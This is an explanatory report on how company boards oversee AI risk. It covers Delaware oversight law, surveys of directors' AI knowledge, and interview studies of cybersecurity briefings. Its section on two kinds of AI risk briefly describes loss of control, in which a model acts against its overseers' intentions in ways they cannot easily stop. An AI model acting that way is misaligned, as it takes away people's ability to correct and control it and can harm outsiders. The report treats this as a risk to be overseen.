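# How company directors come to understand AI risk, and where they misjudge it

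## What a board does and what the law expects it to know

A company's board of directors appoints and supervises its top managers and is legally responsible for overseeing the company. That includes overseeing the company's risks, which for a growing number of boards now include artificial intelligence. Directors seldom see AI risk first-hand. They learn about it from managers, from scores and charts, and from consultants, lawyers and fellow directors, and the information can change each time someone passes it on. How far a board can correct for that depends on how much time its members have and on what a court would hold against them if they did not try.

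### Part-time supervisors

Apple's board in August 2026 was fairly typical of a very large company's. Its eight members were the chief executive, Tim Cook, and seven people from outside the management, including retired heads of Johnson & Johnson and the defence company Northrop Grumman, a co-founder of the investment firm BlackRock, and the head of the biotechnology company Calico. Each of the seven earned between about $413,000 and $557,000 for board work in 2025, according to Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against these directors. Board members who hold no management job are called independent directors, or non-executive directors in Britain. *Where Are We On Cyber?*, by Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, points out that British boards include both executives and non-executives, while German and Austrian boards have no executives.

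Managers run the company every day. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, sets senior pay and otherwise asks questions, all in a handful of meetings. One British non-executive whom Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed put the time available at 16 hours a year "to oversee the entire operation of a company", which is about two working days for a full-time manager. This is one person's estimate, from a set of 18 interviews in 2021, and some boards spend much more time. Zurn (2026), in the Delaware court ruling *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, counted at least 23 meetings of Boeing's safety committee in two and a half years, though these came after two fatal crashes.

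Boards have to fit AI into those hours alongside the accounts, executive pay, acquisitions and their other business. *Governance of AI*, by Marks, Abrash and Probst, reports the results of a Deloitte survey of directors and executives that is now more than a year old. In the survey, 17 per cent of respondents said their board took up AI at every meeting, 19 per cent said once a year, and 31 per cent said it was not on the agenda.

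Boards cover more in their limited time by splitting into committees, small groups of directors who look at one area in more detail. Nearly every listed company has an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and tends to take on any risk that no other committee covers. Some also have a separate risk committee. Everyone Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed said that such committees did most of the board's work on cybersecurity. Management gives the committee a summary, which the committee then summarizes for the full board.

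Managers write nearly all the papers that directors read before a meeting, and they give most of the presentations. In the Deloitte survey, 72 per cent of respondents said their boards talked to the chief information officer or chief technology officer about AI, over half named the chief executive, and only 12 per cent named the chief risk officer. So the person who describes an AI system's risks to the board will often be the person whose department bought or built it.

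The law allows this dependence. Under the California code, which applies to Apple, a director may rely on reports from officers whom she believes to be "reliable and competent", as long as she acts in good faith and inquires further when the circumstances call for it. Delaware has a similar rule. But a director who isn't a specialist may not be able to tell when she needs to inquire further, especially from a paper that looks complete.

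### Two things called AI risk

Directors and their advisers use "AI risk" for two different problems. The first is harm to a company that uses AI, such as when a model misjudges loan applications, an employee pastes confidential files into a chatbot, or a customer sues over bad advice. The company bears most of the loss, and the board can weigh the risk much as it weighs fire or fraud. The second is harm that a company building powerful models can cause to people who have nothing to do with it. This can happen through misuse, when criminals use a model to break into computer systems or work on a weapon, or through loss of control, when a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot easily stop.

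Some of the harm to outsiders comes back to the company, because people sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. Authors, for example, have sued AI developers over the use of their books as training data, and the developers now bear the legal costs. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a bad enough accident could do many times that much damage to the rest of the world. A board that counts only the company's own losses will treat such an accident as no worse than bankruptcy.

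Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and in a public benefit corporation they must also weigh a stated public purpose. A shareholder who sues over failed oversight must show damage to the company, so harm to the public is relevant only if it caused that damage.

### The duty of oversight, step by step

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its Court of Chancery, a specialist business court without juries, has written much of the law on directors' duties. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest, and they let it stand even if it turned out badly. The usual defence is that nobody can reliably tell a foolish risk from a sensible one after a loss. Directors who had to pay for every loss would also stop taking risks that shareholders want.

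Company charters also protect directors. Delaware allows a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence, and such clauses are very common. No clause can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who wants directors to pay for a disaster they failed to see coming therefore has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

The shareholder also has to show this early. Because the claim belongs to the company, he sues on its behalf in a derivative suit, and he must normally ask the board to bring the case first. To skip that step, he needs specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. He cannot yet question witnesses, but he can often get the company's books and records, so many of these cases depend on board papers and minutes.

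The duty of oversight developed within these limits. In a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so would count as bad faith. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Lawyers still repeat this remark, as in *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Claims of this type have been called Caremark claims ever since the ruling.

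Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to breach the duty:

- Directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- Directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from problems that needed their attention. In practice this means ignoring warnings, or "red flags".

Either way, the directors must have known that they were not meeting their obligations.

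For years almost no claim got past these tests, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the board of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports that three people died in a listeria outbreak at the company in 2015, and that it recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The shareholders argued that the directors had no reasonable system for monitoring "mission critical" issues, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. Food safety is plainly such an issue for a company that makes only food. After the ruling, a board could no longer safely defend itself by showing that it generally heard from management. It had to have made some effort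 to stay informed about the risk that could ruin the company.

The revived Blue Bell case went to trial only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony about the company's reporting system had caused surprise in court. Very few such cases reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on Columbia Law School's blog, thinks an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the first to put a public-company director on trial.

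### Why the SolarWinds suit failed

*Marchand* prompted claims that "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain", Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock wrote in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the case closest to what an AI oversight suit might look like. The case concerned SolarWinds, which sold software that ran inside its customers' computer networks. Hackers hid malicious code in the software's updates, which gave them a route into as many as 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon. SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40 per cent, and pension funds sued the directors.

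Glasscock had to take the facts as the shareholders pleaded them. By their account, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the attack. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned another for the following January, which never took place. The company used the password "solarwinds123" from as early as 2017 until late 2019. Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is mission critical for an online software provider, but he still dismissed the suit.

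The lawsuit failed mainly because SolarWinds had not broken any law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors, but neither required the company to adopt particular security measures. They were not "positive law", the judges' term for binding rules that a company can violate. A reporting system also existed, if barely. Two committees had cybersecurity in their remit and at least one had met about it. Glasscock called the reporting "subpar", which is not the same as an utter failure. No red flag had reached the directors either. Management had presented cyberattacks as a general threat that it was handling, and nobody had told the board about the password, so the board could not have ignored it in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Construction Industry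 Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*.

Glasscock left open the possibility that directors could be liable for neglecting a lawful business risk in an extreme case, but he knew of no Delaware decision that had held them liable for it. In dismissing the suit over the Boeing door panel that blew off in flight in 2024, Zurn quoted an earlier judge on how such risks differ from legal ones: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors can look to a statute for what the law requires, but they have no comparable rule for how much to spend on security, and judges do not want to set the amount afterwards.

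### AI harms that no law forbids

Much of what people fear from powerful models falls in a grey area between business judgment and legal compliance. Suppose a developer's board approves a release after management describes the safety tests as reassuring, and criminals then use the model to do great damage. Unless a statute required different tests or barred the release, deciding how much testing was enough looks like a business judgment. AI-specific laws can make a risk a matter of legal compliance, but only if they cover it.

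The shareholder would face other obstacles. Zurn held that a red flag must point to trouble similar to what later hurt the company, and that reports of general risk do not qualify. The warnings before a new kind of accident will mostly be general. Glasscock also doubted that the link to the board is close enough when the immediate cause of the harm is a stranger's crime. His reasoning may apply only in part, since SolarWinds was itself a victim of the hackers, and a developer whose own model did the damage would have a weaker defense. A plaintiff could also argue from *Marchand* that model safety is mission critical for a company that sells models, and that a board with no reporting on it acted in bad faith. That argument seems reasonable, but it is untested.

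No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024) describes a case that came close. A shareholder complained that a telecommunications company had let its parent pool customer data to train AI, but he lost because he had not shown that asking the board first would have been futile. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) covers a ruling on false claims about an AI product, but that case concerned fraud rather than oversight.

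Two complaints filed in 2026 target directors over AI. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes a suit of 24 April in which a shareholder accuses Adobe's directors and officers of knowingly letting the company train language models on pirated books. On 14 August Bottini & Bottini filed a similar suit over Apple's models. The two complaints are nearly identical in places, and both accuse the defendants of following an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach. The lawyers in the Apple case also call earlier copyright suits against other AI developers "blazing red flags".

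These are allegations in federal courts in California, and Delaware precedent does not directly apply to Apple, which is a California company. Still, the shareholders' lawyers chose to sue over copyright and, at Apple, biometric privacy, where there are statutes a company can violate, rather than over whether a board understood what its company's models could do. In the Adobe complaint they use the phrase "violation of positive law".

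### The value of a paper trail

A board's strongest protection is a written record, because liability depends on what directors knew and intended, and minutes are the best evidence of that. At SolarWinds, the minutes of the one briefing noted that managers had presented and that a "discussion ensued". That helped the directors, and no one had to establish what they had learned from the briefing. The Boeing shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own papers, but Zurn read the same material as a sign that the board was paying attention, and possibly even as "evidence that the reporting system is working as it should".

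There is a sound argument for reading board papers this way. If every candid report could later serve as proof of disloyalty, managers would write fewer of them and directors would ask for fewer. But this reading also lets even sincere directors satisfy the court with symbolic oversight, which follows accepted practice but could not detect a problem. Law firms therefore advise boards to document their oversight. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends a "contemporaneous record" of the board's engagement with reported risks. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, recommend minutes too, but they also tell directors to consider whether management's response to a critical risk is adequate, which requires some understanding of the risk.

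Delaware's judges differ in how they treat oversight claims. Yim and colleagues contrast Boeing with a 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a claim proceed against directors who had learned of illegal practices and taken a year and a half to end them, while the bank worked out how to replace the revenue. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the court held that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct at work could also support a claim. The Regions directors were at legal risk because they had understood the warning and, according to the shareholders, put revenue first. A director who sat through the same presentation without understanding it, and who was not deliberately avoiding the truth, would have faced less legal risk.

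## What directors know about AI and which risks they worry about

Most directors say that their boards know little about AI. Marks and colleagues reported a Deloitte survey in which 66 per cent of respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79 per cent in mid-2024. Deloitte questioned 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, about one in six of them executives. The 66 per cent figure is widely quoted, and Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* credits it to the consulting firm McKinsey. *The AI reckoning*, by four McKinsey consultants (Baig, Dave and colleagues, 2025), does give the figure, but its footnote leads back to the Deloitte survey.

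Results from later surveys depend partly on how the questions were worded. *From Principles to Practice*, an April 2026 report from the Conference Board, an American business research group, includes a survey of 130 executives who work on governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Of these, 23 per cent called their board highly fluent in AI, 51 per cent called it moderately fluent, and 25 per cent said it had low fluency or none. In Corporate Board Member's *New Research*, only 8 per cent of directors said their boards had strong AI expertise, the lowest share for any subject in the survey. According to Business Wire, that survey covered 200 American directors in September and October 2025. The two results are compatible, because a board can be moderately fluent without having strong expertise. But all these surveys record people's opinions of themselves or their boards, and none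 tested what directors know.

Directors most often learn about AI on their own. In Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), 55 per cent of board members said they built their knowledge through independent learning, 46 per cent through regular management briefings and 34 per cent through guest speakers and outside advisers.

### How often AI reaches the agenda

Estimates of how much time boards spend on AI depend on the question asked. The National Association of Corporate Directors' *Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that more than 62 per cent of respondents at public companies set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. That figure might include boards that discuss it only once a year.

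Protiviti, a consulting firm, ran its survey with the director-recruitment site BoardProspects in the last quarter of 2025. It asked 772 people, "To what extent is the board integrating AI into its oversight agenda?" Only 26 per cent said AI was a regular topic at every meeting, and another 32 per cent said it came up mainly when the board set strategy. The combined 58 per cent is close to NACD's figure. Protiviti describes the 26 per cent as "one in four directors", although 36 per cent of its respondents were executives with no board seat. It acknowledges that some respondents may have forgotten to count committee discussions.

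Diligent Institute's *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025) asked directors of American public companies whether their board had "formally discussed or adopted any policies related to AI governance, ethics or risk oversight". In August 2025, 22 per cent said their board had adopted formal policies, 31 per cent said it had discussed the matter without adopting any, 29 per cent said the matter was on a coming agenda, and 19 per cent said their board had no plans. Two-thirds of the directors, however, had used generative AI in their own board work. Diligent calls this a "focus-group style survey" and gives no sample size, so the 22 per cent is only a rough indication.

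Researchers can also count what companies disclose, which avoids relying on directors' memories. Baig and colleagues at McKinsey found that 39 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, disclosed some form of board oversight of AI. They counted any company with a committee, a director with AI expertise or an ethics board. ISS-Corporate puts the share at 22 per cent of the S&P 500 in 2025. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), which covers 3,048 American companies, puts it at 8 per cent. The share falls as samples include smaller companies, and McKinsey's definition is also generous. Some boards surely oversee AI without disclosing it. Most of the organizations behind these numbers sell boards advice, training, software or data, so they benefit if directors feel behind.

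### Counting expert directors

Only 2.7 per cent of S&P 500 directors have disclosed AI expertise, up from 1.5 per cent in 2021, according to the Conference Board's April report, the original source of this common claim. Axios cites an unnamed report for a figure that looks much higher, 13 per cent, but that is the share of S&P 500 companies with at least one such director.

Part of the difference comes from counting people in one case and companies in the other. *Enhancing AI Governance*, a study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the index provider MSCI, counted both at 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries between December 2021 and June 2025. It found 286 AI experts among 14,528 directors, or 2 per cent. Yet 25 per cent of the companies had at least one expert at the end of the period, because few boards had more than one.

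The same arithmetic does not fully reconcile the two S&P 500 figures. A board in the index has about 11 seats, so 2.7 per cent of directors is roughly 150 people. Thirteen per cent of companies is 65 boards, which would need more than two experts each on average. That is unlikely, since ISS found that most companies with an AI-skilled director had only one. The two counts probably used different dates or different definitions of expertise. The Conference Board's press release also gives its figures as shares of directors in one place and apparently as shares of companies in another. If 2.7 per cent were a share of companies, it would be inconsistent with every other count.

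| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise, 2025 | 2.7% |
| Tufford and colleagues | Directors at 1,120 companies in developed countries, 2021–2025 | 2% |
| Tufford and colleagues | The same companies with at least one AI expert, June 2025 | 25% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies with at least one AI-skilled director, January 2026 | 16% |
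| Unnamed report cited by Axios | S&P 500 companies with at least one such director | 13% |
| Corporate Board Member | US directors who say their board has strong AI expertise, 2025 | 8% |

Tufford and colleagues counted directors as AI experts only if the biographies that companies publish before shareholder meetings showed professional or academic experience directly relevant to AI. Companies write these biographies to show their directors in a good light, and can leave out a skill or make a short course sound like extensive experience. Still, by any of these counts, most boards have no AI expert.

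### Warnings to investors

Companies warn investors about AI much more often than they report having a director who understands it. According to the Conference Board, the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) gives 58 per cent for 2024 and 72 per cent for 2025. Both 2025 figures come from the Conference Board, but the lower one covers filings available by 15 August, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, and the higher one uses data as of December. The earlier study, at least, counted robotics and automation as AI.

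These warnings appear in Form 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers draft them, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. Once a few competitors have added a paragraph on AI, leaving it out begins to look careless. A majority of directors must sign the form, but they can do so without the board ever discussing AI. A general warning of this kind also would not count as a red flag under the Delaware rulings on SolarWinds and Boeing.

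### Do boards that discuss AI earn more from it?

Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), the press release for its survey, claims that boards with AI as a standing agenda item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns on investment". Its evidence is that 63 per cent of respondents who saw high returns from AI said their board discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw low returns.

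The press release reverses this comparison, but figures in the full report show that the correlation is strong in that direction too. High returns accounted for 18 per cent of respondents, moderate returns for 27 per cent and low returns for 55 per cent. In the moderate group, 29 per cent said their board discussed AI at every meeting. The report's figures therefore imply that about 43 per cent of respondents whose boards discussed AI at every meeting reported high returns, compared with about 9 per cent of other respondents.

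Protiviti's survey is weak evidence that board discussion of AI raises returns. It asked people for their "perception" of returns, and the same people described the board's agenda, so someone enthusiastic about AI might have overstated both. Returns may also lead to board discussion, since a company whose AI projects make money has more to show its directors every quarter than one with two small pilots. Industry may explain some of the link too, because 55 per cent of boards in technology, media and telecommunications discuss AI at every meeting, and many of those companies would probably earn more from AI whatever their directors did. A better test would follow companies over several years and check whether measured returns rose after the board changed its agenda.

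Baig and colleagues cite an MIT finding that companies with "digitally and AI-savvy boards" had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. Return on equity comes from the accounts, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression. But it measures the profitability of the whole business, of which AI may be a small part, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors.

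Even if the link were causal, it would not show that these boards understood AI risk, because much of what they discuss is growth. When Protiviti asked which AI topics boards should cover over the next year, 32 per cent of the high-return group ranked strategy and competition first and 8 per cent ranked a governance framework first, compared with 22 and 15 per cent of the low-return group. Protiviti's explanation, which may be right, is that the more advanced companies already have a framework. CIO&Leader's *80% of non-executive directors believe current board practices and structures are inadequate* reports that 91 per cent of the non-executives surveyed by the research firm Gartner saw AI as an opportunity to create shareholder value rather than a risk. The share of boards that discuss AI risk at every meeting is therefore probably well below 26 per cent.

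### The risks directors name

In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* listed four AI risks that worried boards: data security, regulatory compliance, workforce retraining and employees' use of AI tools that management had not approved. The list came from one person, Beena Ammanath of Deloitte's AI institute. The Conference Board's survey of executives gives similar answers. Asked which AI risks were most significant to their company, 58 per cent named cybersecurity and data breaches, 33 per cent privacy, 28 per cent operational problems and 27 per cent lawsuits. BetaNews' *Most big US companies now flag AI use* reports that reputation is the most common AI risk in companies' filings to investors, cited by 38 per cent, while 20 per cent cite cybersecurity. Reputation may come first because almost any failure can damage it.

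Apart from retraining, which also affects employees, these are mainly harms to the company itself. Developers of the most capable models list different risks in the frontier safety frameworks they publish, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model shows them. These frameworks typically cover help in making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that people can no longer control. Only cyberattacks appear on both lists, but a bank director worries that someone will break into the bank, while a developer also has to worry that its model will help criminals break into thousands of other organizations.

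Whether directors misjudge AI risk depends on the standard used to assess them. For a company that buys AI, a reasonable standard is the company's expected loss (the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its cost) and what the law requires. By that standard, a retailer's directors are right to rank a leak of customer data above a biological weapon, since their decisions have almost no effect on whether someone builds one. A frontier developer's board also has to consider harm to outsiders, which its decisions can make more or less likely. None of these surveys reports separate results for frontier developers' boards, so we can't tell from them whether those boards consider such harm.

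Even the retailer's list is hard to check against what has gone wrong. Public records such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, which tend to cover events that outsiders can see, such as a chatbot's offensive answer. If an employee pastes confidential plans into an unapproved tool, the employer may never find out, and a journalist is even less likely to. A low count of such cases would therefore not prove that directors worry about them too much. Insurance claims and companies' internal incident logs would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

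The wording of a survey also affects which worries respondents report. The executives surveyed by the Conference Board named breaches and lawsuits when asked about their own company. When the question was about the next three years more generally, 75 per cent of the same group expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale and 41 per cent expected it to worsen inequality. They evidently had views about harm to society, but most surveys of boards cover only the business.

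### Not knowing and being wrong

Directors who know they don't understand how an AI system might fail can ask someone, but those who wrongly believe that management has dealt with the problem have no reason to. Most of the survey evidence is about the first group. The 66 per cent in Deloitte's survey said their boards knew little about AI, and in Gartner's survey 80 per cent of non-executives called their boards' practices and structures inadequate for overseeing it. If those boards really are unprepared, the directors have judged them correctly.

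There is less evidence that directors are mistaken. Corporate Board Member reports that in early 2026, 73 per cent of directors were quite or very confident that their board could oversee "the risks and opportunities ahead". The gap between that figure and the 8 per cent with strong AI expertise does not necessarily show overconfidence. The 73 per cent came from a separate poll and referred to risks of every kind, and a director might reasonably feel well prepared overall and weak on AI.

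The Boston Consulting Group's (BCG's) *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 274 directors and 351 chief executives. Seventy-five per cent of the directors said they understood AI at least as well as their peers. This is compatible with Deloitte's result, since those peers may also know very little. Nearly 40 per cent of the chief executives said boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy, and about 60 per cent said their board was rushing. Many also thought directors overestimated what AI could replace. The exact share is unclear because BCG gives it as "more than one-third" in the text and 63 per cent in a chart caption in the online version.

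Chief executives are not neutral judges of boards, which can fire them, and one who dislikes being hurried may well call the board uninformed. If the complaint is fair, though, the board has too much faith in what AI can do and could approve uses that the technology cannot yet handle.

BCG also concludes that limited understanding makes directors impatient, because those who were uncertain of their AI knowledge tended to want faster adoption. But only about 2 per cent of the directors, or five or six people, appear to have described themselves as uncertain. BCG's split of 40, 40 and 20 per cent for this group matches five people dividing two, two and one.

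Two analyses in *Harvard Business Review* go beyond the surveys and describe boards' mistakes. Barsky and Pearlson argued in 2025 that boards overrate their readiness and avoid bad news. If they are right, boards may give confident survey answers partly because they have chosen not to hear about problems. *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot and Madnick, 2026) identifies three failures. Boards lack cybersecurity expertise. They also give too little thought to the security risks of AI because they are enthusiastic about its strategic potential, which fits with Gartner's 91 per cent. And they wrongly believe that complying with regulations makes a company secure. The law does little to discourage that belief, since the directors of SolarWinds won their case largely because the company had broken no binding rule.

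Proudfoot and Madnick recommend that directors concentrate on choosing and supervising strong security executives rather than try to become technical experts themselves. They also recommend that boards discuss AI's risks and strategic benefits in the same conversation.

Experience with AI may make people more worried about it. In Protiviti's survey, 56 per cent of respondents at the companies most advanced in AI named managing its risks as a main obstacle, compared with 20 per cent at companies just starting. Some of the beginners probably haven't yet seen what can go wrong. But they also use less AI and so have less to fear from it. And they could name only three obstacles, so many chose more basic problems, such as unclear objectives.

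Directors with a mistaken view of their company's AI would need regular information to correct it, but only about 15 per cent of boards receive AI-related metrics. Baig and colleagues cite an NACD survey of private companies for this figure.

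## What happens when a technical expert briefs the board: evidence from cybersecurity

Boards faced a similar problem before AI, when they had to start overseeing cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is also technical and changes quickly, and few directors have worked in it. Boards usually learn about it through briefings from the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs the company's cybersecurity. Two groups of researchers have interviewed people on both sides of these briefings.

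For *Inexpert Supervision* (2026), Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 American directors, 11 executives responsible for cybersecurity and 7 consultants who advise boards on it. They counted five of the directors as experts because these five described themselves that way and had been directly responsible for cybersecurity. For three of the directors, the researchers also interviewed the security executive who reported to that director, to compare both accounts of the relationship.

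Opdenbusch and colleagues chose larger organizations, with an average of about 89,000 employees. Their 18 British interviewees were six executives, four non-executive directors, five CISOs and three consultants.

Both teams used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee introduces the researchers to others. This is one of the few ways to reach people this senior, but the interviewees tend to know one another and may share opinions. Opdenbusch and colleagues began with contacts linked to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and they acknowledge that their directors may think about cybersecurity more than most. If so, ordinary boards may do worse. Neither team watched a board meeting or checked whether companies with better oversight had fewer breaches. The evidence is what interviewees said about briefings, and some had reasons to describe them as they did.

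### What the CISO sends up

In the British companies, the CISO or the executive above the CISO generally chose what went into a briefing, without much input from the non-executives. Briefings mostly covered the results of audits, crisis exercises and penetration tests (in which hired hackers try to break in), along with comparisons with other companies. One executive said that the board's figures were a subset of those the CISO used to run security.

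CISOs find this choice difficult. One told Opdenbusch and colleagues that directors sometimes asked about a tiny detail and sometimes complained of too much detail. Another described learning how to talk to boards as "trial and error". They also have very little time. One non-executive imagined a two-minute slot, enough for a chart with a few lines going up or down and a request for money to fix the bad ones.

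Other executives may then change the briefing. At one company the CISO wrote the material and the chief financial officer (CFO) presented it, then passed the directors' questions back. The CISO thought this worked really well, because the CFO removed the jargon and put the risks in a wider context. It also meant that directors never directly questioned the CISO, who knew the most.

Another CISO's papers went through a committee of executives before any director saw them. The CISO also met the audit committee chair before each meeting, often with the chief technology officer, to go into more detail and plan the discussion so that the right issues would come up. The CISO considered this a form of transparency, and it probably was for the chair, but the other directors got a discussion that had already been planned.

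Some directors don't want to hear from the CISO at all. One executive who also chairs boards reported always asking the chief executive, "Where are we on cyber?", and taking a weak answer as a sign of trouble. That is a reasonable test of whether the chief executive is paying attention, but a confident answer is weak evidence that the company is secure.

### Filtering

At the companies Lowry and colleagues studied, CISOs more often brief the board in person, between once a year and once every two months. They are typically two or more levels below the chief executive, so these meetings let them bypass their bosses, but they still have to work for those bosses afterwards. One CISO recalled a former chief information officer who used board presentations "to sell" and told staff to make their performance look as good as possible. "In reality, it wasn't as smooth as we presented to the board,"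 the CISO said. The next chief information officer refused to show directors figures that made security spending look inefficient.

Filtering means selecting or softening what goes to the board to make the reporter or a superior look better, and it doesn't require a false statement. An expert director said the briefings they had seen were either too abstract to examine or too technical to understand, but did not know whether this was deliberate. A consultant had watched talented CISOs rely on charm to calm a board "when things weren't going well".

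Lowry and colleagues surveyed another 33 CISOs, asking what percentage of CISOs at firms in general filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40 per cent, and only one respondent said zero.

The respondents were guessing about other people, whose board papers they would seldom have seen, so the survey does not show that 40 per cent of CISOs filter. It made sense to ask about others, since few people will admit to misleading their own board. But only 2 per cent of those invited replied, and CISOs with a grievance about the practice may have been more likely to answer. The survey suggests that people in the job know filtering happens, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

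Four of the five expert directors considered filtering a concern, as did 12 of the 16 executives and consultants whose views the researchers classified. The fifth expert director had mixed views. Nonexpert directors were less worried, with roughly half unconcerned according to both the paper's counts and its percentages, although the two do not match. One compared CISOs to internal auditors, who are "not trying to hide things".

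Another nonexpert gave a better reason to trust CISOs. An outside auditor also reports to the board from time to time, and a CISO can use a bad finding to ask for more money. This gives the CISO an incentive to be candid, and one who wants a bigger budget may even gain from frightening the directors. Once the board has paid, though, the CISO and the chief information officer need to show that the money worked, so bad news makes them look bad.

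### The questions directors ask

All 18 British interviewees said a non-executive's main job was to ask the right questions. Experts interviewed by Lowry and colleagues said nonexperts often asked superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or reacted to the news by asking "Could that happen to us?" Several CISOs got more questions after a well-known company was hacked, and some interviewees said this interest faded along with the news coverage.

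Learmount (2026) found much the same in 23 interviews with CISOs, directors, regulators and others for *Beyond the Firewall*, a report published with the cybersecurity firm Istari. One CISO said that directors nodded at a colour-coded chart of risks and asked only whether the company was green or red. Another said that directors claimed to be "all over cyber" and then asked how many software patches the team had installed last month. Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed people in the first half of 2021, about four years before Learmount's research, so the problem does not seem to have gone away with time. Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues (2026) interviewed 42 directors, advisers and executives for *Recommendations for Advancing Cybersecurity Governance in the Boardroom* and also concluded that old difficulties persist even though boards give cybersecurity more attention.

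One of Opdenbusch and colleagues' main findings is that directors may stay quiet because they are afraid of looking ignorant. An executive told the researchers that some directors regard technology as "a dark art", and a non-executive said that, because boards don't understand security, managers "can probably get away with an awful lot". A consultant in the American study said that fear of embarrassment would stop directors from asking what an acronym meant.

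This fear gets more emphasis than the evidence supports. Only four of the 18 British interviewees raised it, and the quoted remarks describe other people's fear. One nonexpert American director said that directors are "not afraid of not knowing what we don't know". Few people would admit to such a fear in an interview, though. It plausibly explains some of the silence, but nobody has shown how much.

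Directors can take a first question from lists published by professional associations, but follow-up questions are harder. Suppose a CISO says that the company could restore its systems from backups within a day. A nonexpert may accept the answer and move on, while someone who has lived through an attack might ask when the team last restored everything at once, and whether an intruder could delete the backups too. A consultant told Lowry and colleagues that expertise shows in "the second, and third, and fourth, and fifth questions". One expert director described the conversation without that expertise as "a dialogue of the deaf", in which the board nods and thanks the CISO.

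Lowry and colleagues classified their interviewees' views on whether expertise substantially changes the questions directors ask. All five expert directors thought it does, as did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants; the other had mixed views. Of the 13 nonexpert directors, three agreed, eight disagreed and two had mixed views.

Expert and nonexpert directors both have a personal interest in how they judge the value of expertise on the board. Experts are there partly because of their expertise, and nonexperts who said it helped would be admitting that they are less useful. CISOs and consultants are more neutral, although some may hope to join boards themselves. It also takes some knowledge to recognize a better question. One nonexpert director said an expert colleague's questions were no different from anyone else's, except perhaps a little more technical. That director may have been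 right, or may have missed the point of the questions.

The most persuasive answers come from nonexperts who praised a more knowledgeable colleague, because they gained nothing by doing so. One called such a colleague "a godsend" for raising things the others had not thought about. Another said a colleague asked slightly better questions because he knew "where some of the stumps are underneath the water".

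### When the CISO teaches the board

Since most directors know little about cybersecurity, CISOs often teach them. Nearly all the CISOs in the American study did some teaching, in board meetings or informally. One of the American executives pointed out that nobody has to explain to an audit committee how a financial statement works. One British CISO's audit committee chair asked, "Can you write me a book on cyber?" Another British CISO said that non-executives had to be educated "before they could be challenging".

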